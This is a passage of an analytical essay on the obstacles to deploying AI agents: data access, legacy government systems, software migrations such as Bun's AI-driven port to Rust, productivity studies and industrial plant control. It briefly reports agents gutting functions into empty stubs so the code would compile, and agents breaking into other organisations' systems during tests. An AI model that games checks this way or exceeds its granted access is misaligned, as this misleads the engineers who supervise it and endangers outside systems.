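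Palantir dealt with this by having at least a third of its staff work on site with customers, where they set up the software, trained users and negotiated for data. The company looked for customers whose survival was at risk. It won the support of executives, made itself useful to front-line workers, and relied on both groups to overcome the middle managers. According to the essay, this method is almost impossible to make routine, let alone automate. Getting the data didn't guarantee a result. At the customer where the author worked, about ten data scientists produced a risk score for another department, but the department's head discarded it because he didn't believe in probabilities.

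Cleaning the data was slow for a different reason. Two columns of identical numbers might be the same sensor recorded twice, or two sensors that happened to agree during that run. An engineer can safely delete one column only if it is a duplicate, and the numbers don't show whether it is, so someone has to ask a person who knows the machine. A software engineer at a clinical research company described a similar case in a reply to the essay. Doctors running a drug trial insisted on entering "Investigator Decision" as a reason for stopping treatment, although the standard list had only "Physician Decision". Staff later had to convert every such entry because the American drug regulator accepts only the standard terms.

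The essay estimates that the effort of negotiating over data and cleaning it grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, and that large business software often takes a year or more to set up. It predicts that AI will be very valuable to industry but will spread as fast as people negotiate and learn, as office computers did.

Her account is good evidence of how a project can stall, but not of how often projects do, because companies in serious trouble that hire outsiders to sort out their data are probably worse organised than most. Some of the resistance was to Palantir as an outside company. A firm that runs an agent on its own computers would avoid some of that resistance, but would still have rival departments and contradictory rules.

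### What official audits have found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise. GAO scored the 69 systems they named on features such as age, supplier support and security, and listed the worst 11 in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). These were 23 to 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses, which is a reason to be careful about connecting anything new to them. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 the agencies had finished modernising three of them.

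GAO was looking for the worst systems, so its list shows how long a hard case can last but not how common hard cases are. GAO says nobody knows the full extent of old technology in the federal government. The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion in 2025, or 79 percent of their IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems, but they don't have to report how much of that goes to old systems. GAO does have an overall count for air traffic control. In 2024 it reported that 105 of 138 legacy systems there were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable.

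Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that about 28 percent of central government's systems were legacy in 2024, based on answers from more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. The share in individual organisations ranged from 10 to 60 percent, and about 15 percent of respondents couldn't estimate theirs. The department counts a system as legacy if, for example, the supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it. Most private firms use a broader definition.

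Old systems can affect a much larger share of jobs than their share of all systems, because one job may need several systems. If each system has a 28 percent chance of being old, independently of the others, a job that needs five systems has an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.72⁵) of involving at least one old one. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of DSIT's range.

| Systems the job needs | Chance of at least one old system if 10% are old | If 28% are old | If 60% are old |
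|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 81% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The true figures are probably lower, because old systems tend to be found together, so some jobs involve several and others none. Old systems can also connect well to other software. But the calculation shows why an office with mostly modern software may still have few jobs that an agent can do from start to finish.

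DSIT's respondents were also dissatisfied with their data. Only 27 percent thought their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive view of their operations, and 70 percent said their data was poorly coordinated and did not give them a single reliable version of the facts. The environment department, Defra, reported that some of its own agencies regard their data as proprietary and resist sharing it. In extreme cases, public bodies that had supplied data to another organisation couldn't get it back. This evidence that owners are reluctant to share data comes from a different sector and a much larger survey than the Palantir essay's, and it supports the essay on the point where it most needed support.

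In March 2024, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, by Britain's National Audit Office, named legacy systems and access to data as fundamental barriers to using AI in government. A year later, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, warned that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption in the public sector at risk. Of the 72 highest-risk old systems on the government's list, 21 still had no funding for repairs. The committee also found little evidence of any AI tool in successful use at scale, although 70 percent of the bodies in the audit office's survey were piloting or planning one.

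These are informed judgements, without a count of the AI projects that failed because of data or integration. Projects may also fail for other reasons. In the audit office's survey, 70 percent of government bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier. DSIT adds that the Treasury asks for a clear case that benefits exceed costs, but only 8 percent of AI projects show measurable benefits and 16 percent show forecast costs. A pilot with excellent data might therefore still end because nobody could run it or justify it.

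More recent figures are scarce. DSIT suspended its regular assessment of old systems in 2025 because departments found it burdensome. As a result, there is no comprehensive account of which systems departments have since repaired or retired, according to a minister's answer of April 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The official severity scores also aren't a reliable measure of where staff waste most time on manual workarounds, according to a DSIT letter summarised in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Even a complete list of old systems would therefore be a poor guide to where agents will have trouble.

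### What agents can do for themselves

Much of this work consists of reading, typing and checking, and agents can do more and more of it. Software can already read paper documents in some public offices. For example, the department that pays British benefits uses AI to scan incoming post for signs that a claimant is vulnerable, according to DSIT. An agent that can operate screens made for people could also re-enter a Pension Credit claim into each old system that lacks an API. This would be slower than a direct connection and suit single claims better than a search for patterns in a million records, but it would save the case worker time immediately.

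The 2024 essay's discussion of data cleaning is probably its most outdated part. Its author had tried ChatGPT and Claude and found it quicker to write short scripts herself, though she expected such models to help substantially in time. Models have become far better at programming since then. An agent still can't tell from two identical columns whether the factory has one sensor or two, but it can search the machine's manual or ask the operator. It could also collect all such questions and send them together, so that the operator could answer them in an hour instead of being interrupted over a month.

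The technical work can be fast even without a language model once someone has released the data. Splink, a program from Britain's justice ministry, links a million records a minute. By Amdahl's law, the time that agents save on a whole project depends on how much of it is technical. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it for negotiating access and half for cleaning and connecting the data. If agents do the technical half ten times as fast, the project still takes more than six and a half months. If negotiation takes only a tenth of the year, the project takes a little over two months. The audits don't report this split, although it would be a better guide to the effect of agents than the age of the systems is.

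A reader of the essay who worked in software expected the main connections to exist within "a few years at most". He argued that large companies already saw their data as a strategic asset, and that even the AI of the time would greatly speed up integration.

A new firm could avoid this problem by keeping all its records in one system designed for AI agents. If this makes it much cheaper to run, it may take customers from older firms before they have finished connecting their own software. This seems quite likely in accounting or advertising, where a new firm needs little besides staff and computers. It is less likely in insurance, where established firms have decades of claims data to help them set prices, or in any business that must exchange records with hospitals and banks. New firms cannot compete with government offices such as the one that runs Pension Credit.

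Another reader went further and suggested that a very capable AI could learn from published research, control its own laboratory robots and develop new technologies without any company's private data. The essayist agreed that this could matter enormously, but in 2024 she expected it only where experiments are easy to automate, such as those that involve moving liquids between containers and photographing the results. She doubted that a machine would soon do everything a chemist does at a bench.

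### Forethought on data bottlenecks

An agent needs current records to handle a claim, but its developer may also need thousands of past examples to teach it the job. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, concludes that a shortage of such training data would somewhat delay the automation of most work but would not prevent it from happening rapidly.

The argument depends on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software very quickly on roughly the same hardware. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Developers could hardly collect that much data for every occupation. But AI systems doing research at great speed might find ways for models to learn from as few examples as people need, or fewer.

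Forethought argues that learning methods developed inside a data centre could work on real jobs, because a learning method can transfer to new tasks even when a trained system can't. The AlphaZero learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began with text and later worked for images and sound. With an efficient method, a thousand people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience. Where only one person does a particular job, the AI would have to learn more slowly by watching that person.

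Forethought is less sure that companies would agree. A company's data may protect it from competitors, who could benefit if it sold the data to an AI developer. The developer could offer more than the company expects to earn in future, or train a system that only this company may use. Forethought thinks such deals are likely but gives an example in which they fail. Three firms supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's yearly profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the firm that refused takes $4 because the others can't do without it. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, down from $2. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have earned more by refusing. So the firms may keep their data even though a sale by all three could make each of them richer. Forethought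 doesn't claim to know how realistic this is.

Forethought's overall guess is that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. That explosion may not happen, and Forethought thinks shortages of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to come first. The estimate also depends on competition, because once one firm in an industry uses AI, its rivals can't refuse for long. Public bodies have no such rivals, and DSIT's review found that their leaders get little reward for digitising services. Forethought concedes that rules about customer data could add real delay in heavily regulated industries.

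Forethought's argument is still a good answer to the claim that AI must spend decades collecting examples of every job. It is less relevant to the problem of access to live systems, because an AI that had learned everything about Pension Credit would still need permission to open and change the records.

### Permission and responsibility

There is a strong argument that firms can use AI without perfect data. They could give an agent the same access as a human employee. Offices hire clerks without first connecting all their databases, and the clerks process claims with the existing systems. If a firm would benefit greatly from hiring thousands of excellent clerks, it should also benefit from agents that are as good and have the same access.

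A firm that connects an AI agent to its systems must still decide who approves the agent's access. Some banks, for example, grant access separately for each project and record who signed for it, so that they can hold someone responsible if things go wrong. Someone would have to sign for the agent too. Banks also set a clerk's permissions with some idea of how much damage one person can do in a day. An agent may change thousands of records in the time a clerk needs for ten, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which gave firms a reason to restrict agents' access. A firm can let an agent read records but not change them, limit how many it opens, or have a person approve each change. Such limits reduce the damage from mistakes, but they also remove some of the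 speed the firm wanted from the agent. Who must pay for the mistakes that remain is a question of liability law.

People can give AI access to existing software and data in an afternoon if they have a strong enough reason. Three British departments worked together to automate residency checks for more than six million people under the EU Settlement Scheme, which DSIT says they did at record pace. Palantir chose customers in danger of going out of business, because their executives were willing to overrule managers who were withholding data. Firms that lose customers to cheaper, AI-based rivals will feel similar pressure, so access in competitive industries may come much faster than past projects suggest. A benefits office won't lose its claimants to a rival, and its managers take a personal risk if they approve an agent that then makes mistakes, so they may not grant access until long after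 the agent is able to do the work.

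## Replacing old software with the help of AI

A benefits office that can't easily connect an AI agent to its old systems could replace them instead. Many owners of old software have put off replacing it because the work took programmers years and sometimes failed. AI can now write programs much faster than people can, so old software could largely disappear within a few years if programming was the main obstacle. But owners also have to find out what the old system does, show that the new one does the same, and switch without harming anyone. AI speeds up these steps by very different amounts.

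### Why old systems survive

Software has technical debt when postponed repairs or an outdated design make later changes slower and riskier. Much of the oldest debt is in mainframes, the large central computers on which banks and governments process payments. Programmers have added rules to these systems for decades, for example to apply a new tax law or to handle the customers of an acquired bank, often without writing down their reasons. OpenLegacy, a company that sells modernisation software, describes collections of thousands of programs written by people who retired long ago. The code is then the only full record of the rules, and programmers can't tell from it which rules the law requires and which are old mistakes.

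Many of these systems also lack automated tests, the small programs that check whether software still gives the right answers. Without them, a programmer who changes one line can't quickly tell what else has changed. Other software depends on the old system too. Backbase, which sells banking software, writes that the connections around a bank's old core make up most of what the bank runs. For example, the accounts department's daily report may depend on a quirk of the old system that nobody remembers introducing.

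The biggest risk comes during the changeover. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved five million customer accounts to a new platform in a single weekend. Customers lost access to their accounts, fraud rose sharply, and TSB did not fully resolve the disruption until December. In February 2026, according to OpenLegacy, which cites The Rio Times, a migration at Bancolombia locked more than 20 million customers out for days, and the bank's backups also failed. A manager who keeps the old system for another year avoids this risk, and won't be blamed if a successor has to replace it.

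### The steps of a migration

A team starts by working out what rules the old code follows. OpenLegacy says this used to take months of manual documentation and that AI now does it well. A person who knows the business still has to check the results program by program. Suppose a pension program subtracts a small amount from payments to everyone born in a certain year. An agent can find the rule, and perhaps the law behind it, but someone at the pension office has to decide whether to keep it.

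The next step is translating the code, which is the step AI speeds up most. IBM, which has a commercial interest in customers keeping its mainframes, argues that translation leaves most of the work undone. The team must still redesign the data storage, replace the environment the old programs ran in, and make sure that no payment is lost or sent twice.

To check that the new system behaves like the old one, the team gives both the same inputs and compares the results. Agents can write thousands of such tests, using the old system's answers as the standard. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and they preserve the old system's mistakes along with its rules.

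Then the old and new systems handle real work side by side while staff investigate every difference. The team can also replay last year's transactions through the new system in a few days. But a replay doesn't show how staff and connected systems will react, and a cautious owner may want to watch the new system through a real year-end, which AI agents can't bring forward.

The last step is to switch customers to the new system. Moving them in small groups is safer than moving them all in a weekend, but the owner must then keep two systems consistent for longer. AI helps least with this step, and careless use of it earlier can make the switch worse. BCG's *Six Myths CIOs Must Avoid in AI-Based IT Modernization* (2026) warns that teams using one model for every task may get fast but brittle results and discover the problems only at integration or changeover.

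The technology blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of the software development cycle but gives no separate figure for migrations. Suppose a bank needs 30 months to replace a system, and coding takes 30 percent of that time, or nine months. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up coding alone, and then other steps as well. How the remaining 21 months are divided among the other steps is an assumption.

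| Step | Months without AI | Coding 10 times as fast | Rules and tests also twice as fast | Rules and tests also 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the rules | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Testing for equal behaviour | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Running both systems | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Switching and training staff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 11.1 |

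By Amdahl's law, coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.37 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast. The project takes less than a year only if AI speeds up rule recovery and testing about as much as coding. It would then take 11 months, nine of them spent running both systems and switching to the new one. The bank can shorten those nine months only by accepting more risk or finding a quicker way to become confident in the new system.

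### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The migration covered all 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Developers use Bun to run and package code in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns Rust code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before the code runs.

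Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he had AI agents translate all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once and wrote as many as 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked at first. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and started on the tests. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. He merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two of the project's 11 days, so even in this rapid rewrite most of the time went into making the code work.

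The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He says they would never have done it, so AI made the rewrite worthwhile rather than just faster. Comparing how long projects take with and without AI misses this effect, which could be large if many software owners have shelved similar projects.

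Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. But Willison (2026) provides some outside support for one of his claims, that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest regular release.

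Sumner, the supervising engineer, had plenty to do. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code began to undo one another's work. Later, when he told them to make everything compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He stopped both problems by correcting the instructions rather than the code. A supervisor who knew Bun less well might have taken much longer to notice them.

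Bun was also unusually easy to port from Zig to Rust. Its test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so the same tests could be run on both versions. Sumner knew the code and could decide to go ahead. The port kept the old design, and there were no customer records to convert. Users could keep the old version and switch when they liked, so there was no single day on which everything had to work.

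Even these tests missed 19 faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. One arose because Zig runs certain checks in every version of the program, while Rust drops them from the version that users receive. An instruction inside one of these checks therefore worked in the developers' version but was missing from the users' version. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. Developers can put up with a few such faults in a tool they can roll back, but a pension office whose software had 19 unknown faults might pay thousands of people the wrong amount before anyone noticed.

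Checking took longer than rewriting. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and his team then did 11 rounds of security review and further cleanup. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison found that the latest regular release was still the old Zig version and that the Rust version was available only for testing. Some of that time went into improvements unrelated to the port, but if a tool with a million checks needs more than two months to go from a finished translation to a release, a payment system with few tests will probably need much longer.

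The result should transfer best to programs whose behaviour is easy to record, such as those that take one file and produce another. Agents could write the missing tests for these programs before translating the code. The result transfers less well to systems whose correct behaviour depends on what other systems and people do.

### Payment firms and Canada's pensions

Most public evidence on mainframes comes from companies with something to sell. *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports that the payments company Fiserv completed a mainframe project in 17 months that would otherwise have taken at least 29. AWS credits a tool that it sells. The 29 months is an estimate, but even if it is right, the project went about 1.7 times as fast. In the table above, that falls between speeding up coding alone and also doubling the speed of rule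 recovery and testing. AWS also says that BMW cut its testing time by 75 percent. If other firms achieve that, AI has begun to shorten testing, one of the steps that limit a migration most.

mLogica's *The AI Trap in Mainframe Modernization* claims that analysts have yet to identify a major mainframe customer with a complete AI rewrite in production. mLogica sells other methods of migration, so its claim deserves as much caution as AWS's. Both could be right. AWS says it uses conventional software to analyse the old code and AI to speed up the work, whereas mLogica is talking about AI writing a new system from scratch. mLogica also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that more than 70 percent of attempts to leave the mainframe will fail. That is an expectation about the future, so it can't count as evidence of how such projects have gone.

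Canada's benefits programme is better documented, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI carried out the migration. In 2017 the government set aside C$1.75 billion to move its pension and unemployment benefits to a new platform. It now expects to spend up to C$6.6 billion, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Cost of federal IT project explodes to up to $6.6 billion* (2026). According to openparliament.ca, Patty Hajdu, the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that the estimate covers work until 2031 and that nobody could have known the full cost at the start. She also said that some other countries' modernisation programmes had cost far more than first estimated.

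The government has finished one part of the programme, moving 7.4 million recipients of Old Age Security, a basic pension, off a 60-year-old system. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the programme describes this as a success. The government completed the move in March 2025 and planned nine months for further patches and updates, according to its *Question Period Note* on Old Age Security. But some payments were late. Andréanne Larouche, an opposition member of parliament, told a hearing that 85,000 seniors were affected, a little over 1 percent of recipients, as reported by openparliament.ca. In February 2026 a senator complained that some people had waited months for their first pension while others received one they had chosen to defer. Staff blamed data migration, lack of training and unclear procedures, according to the Senate of Canada's *Common Benefit Delivery Platform*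 (2026).

Faster programming would have done little about two of those three causes. Canada also didn't have to write the core of its new system. After a competition in 2021, it chose Cúram, existing software used to deliver more than 900 social programmes in nearly 20 countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Human Resources, Skills and Social Development* (2026). Almost four years passed between choosing a working product and moving the last pensioners onto it. If AI had produced the same software for free in 2021, the government would still have had to adapt it to Canadian law, convert the records and train the staff. AI agents could have helped adapt the software and convert the records, perhaps a lot.

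Owners may also use AI to keep their mainframes. Gartner (2026) advises many customers to use AI to modernise the system in place instead of moving off it, and expects 75 percent of vendors that help companies leave mainframes to change their business or close by 2030. Modernising in place may be good enough for the wider economy, because an old system slows the spread of AI when other software can't use it or nobody dares to change it. If agents can explain the COBOL, write the missing tests and connect the system to modern software, a bank can start using AI without switching to a new system. The share of old systems still in use could then remain high in 2035 even if they no longer slowed the spread of AI.

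### What faster programming has produced

Researchers have much better data on programming in general than on migrations. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be between 2 and 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

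The tools tested in this trial are long out of date, though people still cite it. In February 2026 METR, which ran the trial, published results from a second one with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten of the original developers now needed 18 percent less time with AI, while the new participants needed 4 percent less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It calls the data "very weak evidence" and is redesigning the experiment. Its later survey of 349 technical workers avoids the problem of withheld tasks but depends on people's own estimates. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that they believed AI had raised the value of their work to between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have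 been.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review, and merging adds it to the shared code. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Proposed pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

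Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month, and their preferred estimate is a 46 percent gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had instead grown from 35 to 61 lines.

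The company's programmers could use as much AI as they liked, but they gained less from it on older code, the kind that most needs replacing. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in earlier ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Even the company's oldest code dates from 2012, so it is far newer than a 60-year-old pension system. The newer collections also used more modern languages, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

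The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, and each reviewer's load doubled. Human review had become a limit, which the company chose to relax, mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers reversed more changes, but the number of reversals grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. This is encouraging, but He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public AI projects. People typically reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without visible AI use, and the share was about eight percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears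 when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

A firm can relax review in this way for a customer-service product. The owner of a payment system would need better evidence before doing the same, and gathering it would use up some of the time AI saved.

### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain at each stage of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the percentage increase for each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that the developer offers to users.

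| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Adding up each row gives the paper's headline increases of about 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases. These totals combine effects on different groups of developers, since the autocomplete data come from 2022 and the rest from 2025. They also slightly overstate the drop from commits to releases, because the 180 percent includes commits by agents working alone, while the 30 percent includes nothing from those agents. Without them, commits rise by about 140 percent. Part of the remaining gain may reflect developers adopting tools when they expect to be busy, since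 adopters of Docker, a tool without AI, also increased their commits by 23 percent.

Demirer and colleagues read the pattern as evidence of weak links. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. But they fitted this number to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. When they used it to predict how agents that work with the developer would affect the number of files, commits and pull requests, the predictions were much too low. For agents that work alone, the prediction was about right for commits but much too low for pull requests. The agents had also started to help with later stages, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents improve.

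Since the middle of 2025, developers have put more new apps on most of the four marketplaces the paper covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of them. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises this result for managers and adds Demirer's advice to move people from coding to the later stages. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Neither explanation has much to do with replacing old systems, which already have millions of users. The data show that human work after coding can limit output, but they leave out software that firms write for themselves, so they don't show how much it limits output inside a bank.

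The gain from AI may grow over time because developers get practice or because the models improve, and the cause affects how fast AI can spread. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output kept rising the longer they used AI, but the researchers couldn't separate practice from better models. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell, stayed level for months, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If practice is the cause, each firm needs its own months of learning, whereas better models would help all the firms that already use the tool at once. Either way, one company reached its target in ten months, far less than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the whole economy.

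### Finding flaws and installing repairs

Somebody has to keep an old system secure until its owner replaces it, and AI is changing this work too. Since the port, Sumner's team has run automatic tests that continuously feed unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When a test finds a fault, Claude reproduces it and proposes a repair for a person to review. By July the tests had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed repairs, few enough for a small team to check.

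The fixes reached users more slowly. On 8 July, the Rust version fixed 128 bugs of all kinds from the last Zig version, but that Zig version was still the latest regular release, so only users who chose the test version had the fixes.

Installing repairs is much harder on a system that a government can't switch off for an afternoon. Most of the US federal systems on the Government Accountability Office's list already had known weaknesses, so finding weaknesses was not the agencies' main problem. If a supplier no longer supports its product, an AI agent could perhaps write the repairs, but staff would still have to test them and find a time to install them. If staff can install 20 repairs a month and learn of 15 flaws, they keep up. If AI raises the number of flaws found to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, unless AI also helps staff test and install repairs faster. A growing backlog would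 be a strong reason to replace the system sooner.

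## Putting AI in control of working industrial plants

A refinery has only one set of valves, so it can't run old and new control systems side by side and compare their results, as a bank can when it replaces its payment software. If an AI system opens the wrong valve, operators can't undo the physical effects by restoring a backup. Plant owners therefore hand over control in small steps, and faster computers don't shorten all of them.

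### How a plant works

An industrial control system consists of the computers and software that run physical equipment in places such as refineries, steel mills and power stations. A large one may connect hundreds of thousands of sensors, valves and motors, according to Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), who work for ABB, a maker of such systems. Their paper, *Spec2Control*, uses a fertiliser reactor as an example. Sensors measure how full and how hot the reactor is. A programmable controller, a small computer connected to the equipment, reads the sensors, calculates new valve positions and sends them out. It repeats this cycle one to ten times a second. It also enforces interlocks, fixed rules linking one device to another. In this reactor, acid may flow only while the tank is between 20 and 90 percent full.

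Supervisory software shows human operators the whole process, and they set the targets that the controllers hold, such as the temperature of a furnace in a steel mill. Operators also handle situations that nobody programmed for. Many plants still depend heavily on their expertise in these situations, according to *From Detection to Action* (2026).

A separate safety system shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. It has its own sensors and controllers, so a fault in the ordinary controls shouldn't disable it. Engineers certify it against standards such as IEC 61508, which has four levels of reliability. At the third level, a safety function that the plant rarely needs must fail less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. This would be hard to show for a neural network. Owners avoid the problem by letting AI adjust the ordinary controls and leaving the safety system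 alone.

Plants keep their equipment for decades because replacing it means stopping production. Suppose a plant earns $1 million a day and needs ten days to replace its controllers. The owner loses $10 million before paying for any equipment, and engineers must then retest every interlock. It is cheaper to wait for a planned shutdown, when the plant stops for inspection and repairs anyway. If shutdowns come every four years, a project that just misses one waits almost four years. These waits delay new valves and sensors much more than AI software, which can often send instructions through the existing control system.

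### From past records to full control

Owners usually introduce AI in four stages. The table shows what each typically requires, though the details vary by company and country.

| Stage | What the plant must prove | Who approves it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of past records | Patterns in old data also hold in new data | Maintenance or process engineers | An unnecessary inspection or a missed fault |
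| Advice to operators | The advice is better than what operators would have done | The plant manager, then an operator each time | Nothing if the operator notices, otherwise as much as a human mistake |
| Control within fixed limits | The process stays stable, and normal control can take over at any moment | The plant manager and safety engineers | Wasted energy, poor product or a switch back to normal control |
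| Control of the whole process | The AI can handle start-ups, shutdowns and rare faults | Senior management and safety assessors, often also insurers or regulators | A stopped plant, damaged equipment or, if the safety system also fails, deaths |

AI can be valuable in a plant before it controls anything. For example, it can predict when a bearing will fail from traces of metal in a machine's oil (IMD, *Beyond chatbots*, 2025). But records of how a plant used to run are a poor guide to running it differently. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an AI system trained to cool large buildings. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so its records showed little variation in its actions. Models trained on those records often predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. To learn what other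 settings would do, the AI had to try them on the real equipment, which produced only about 300 data points a day.

When an AI only advises, its owners can see its decisions before they take effect, but someone has to carry them out. Google's data centres began using AI advice on cooling in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the centres' operators found following the advice took too much effort, and asked whether the AI could act directly. This second, advisory stage may therefore be short where the advice is good and frequent.

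### Why a good average is not enough

Google's cooling system makes a decision every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. The table shows how many errors to expect at that rate and at one decision a second, which is typical of the system's lower-level controllers.

| Error rate | Errors a year, one decision every five minutes | Errors a year, one decision a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 | 31,536 |
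| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 315 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 3 |

Most errors are harmless, but a few may cost more than all the good decisions save, so a plant could lose money even if the AI's typical decision is better than any operator's. Suppose an AI controller saves a plant $1,000 a day, and one kind of mistake forces a shutdown that costs $2 million. One shutdown cancels 2,000 days of savings. If the AI makes a decision every five minutes, it must make that mistake no more than once in 576,000 decisions to break even.

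Frequent AI errors also make accidents more likely, even though the AI has no access to the safety system, because that system has to act more often. If it fails once in 1,000 times and has to act once a year, the plant can expect an accident every 1,000 years. If the AI's mistakes trigger it 105 times a year, the plant can expect an accident about every ten years.

Proving that a system rarely fails takes a long time. After a trial with no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about three failures per trial period. A system that runs for 35 days without a failure could still have 31 failures a year, and one that runs for a full year without a failure could still have three. In the example above, showing that the AI would at least break even takes 6,000 days without a shutdown, which is more than 16 years at one plant or 60 days at 100 identical plants.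 But if all 100 plants run the same software and are tested only in summer, they might all fail in the same way in winter.

Owners can put AI in control sooner by limiting the damage its errors can cause. At Google, the AI discards actions it rates as low-confidence. Both the AI and the local control system then check the chosen action against safety limits, and operators can switch back to the old rules at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

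### Cooling, chemicals and gas

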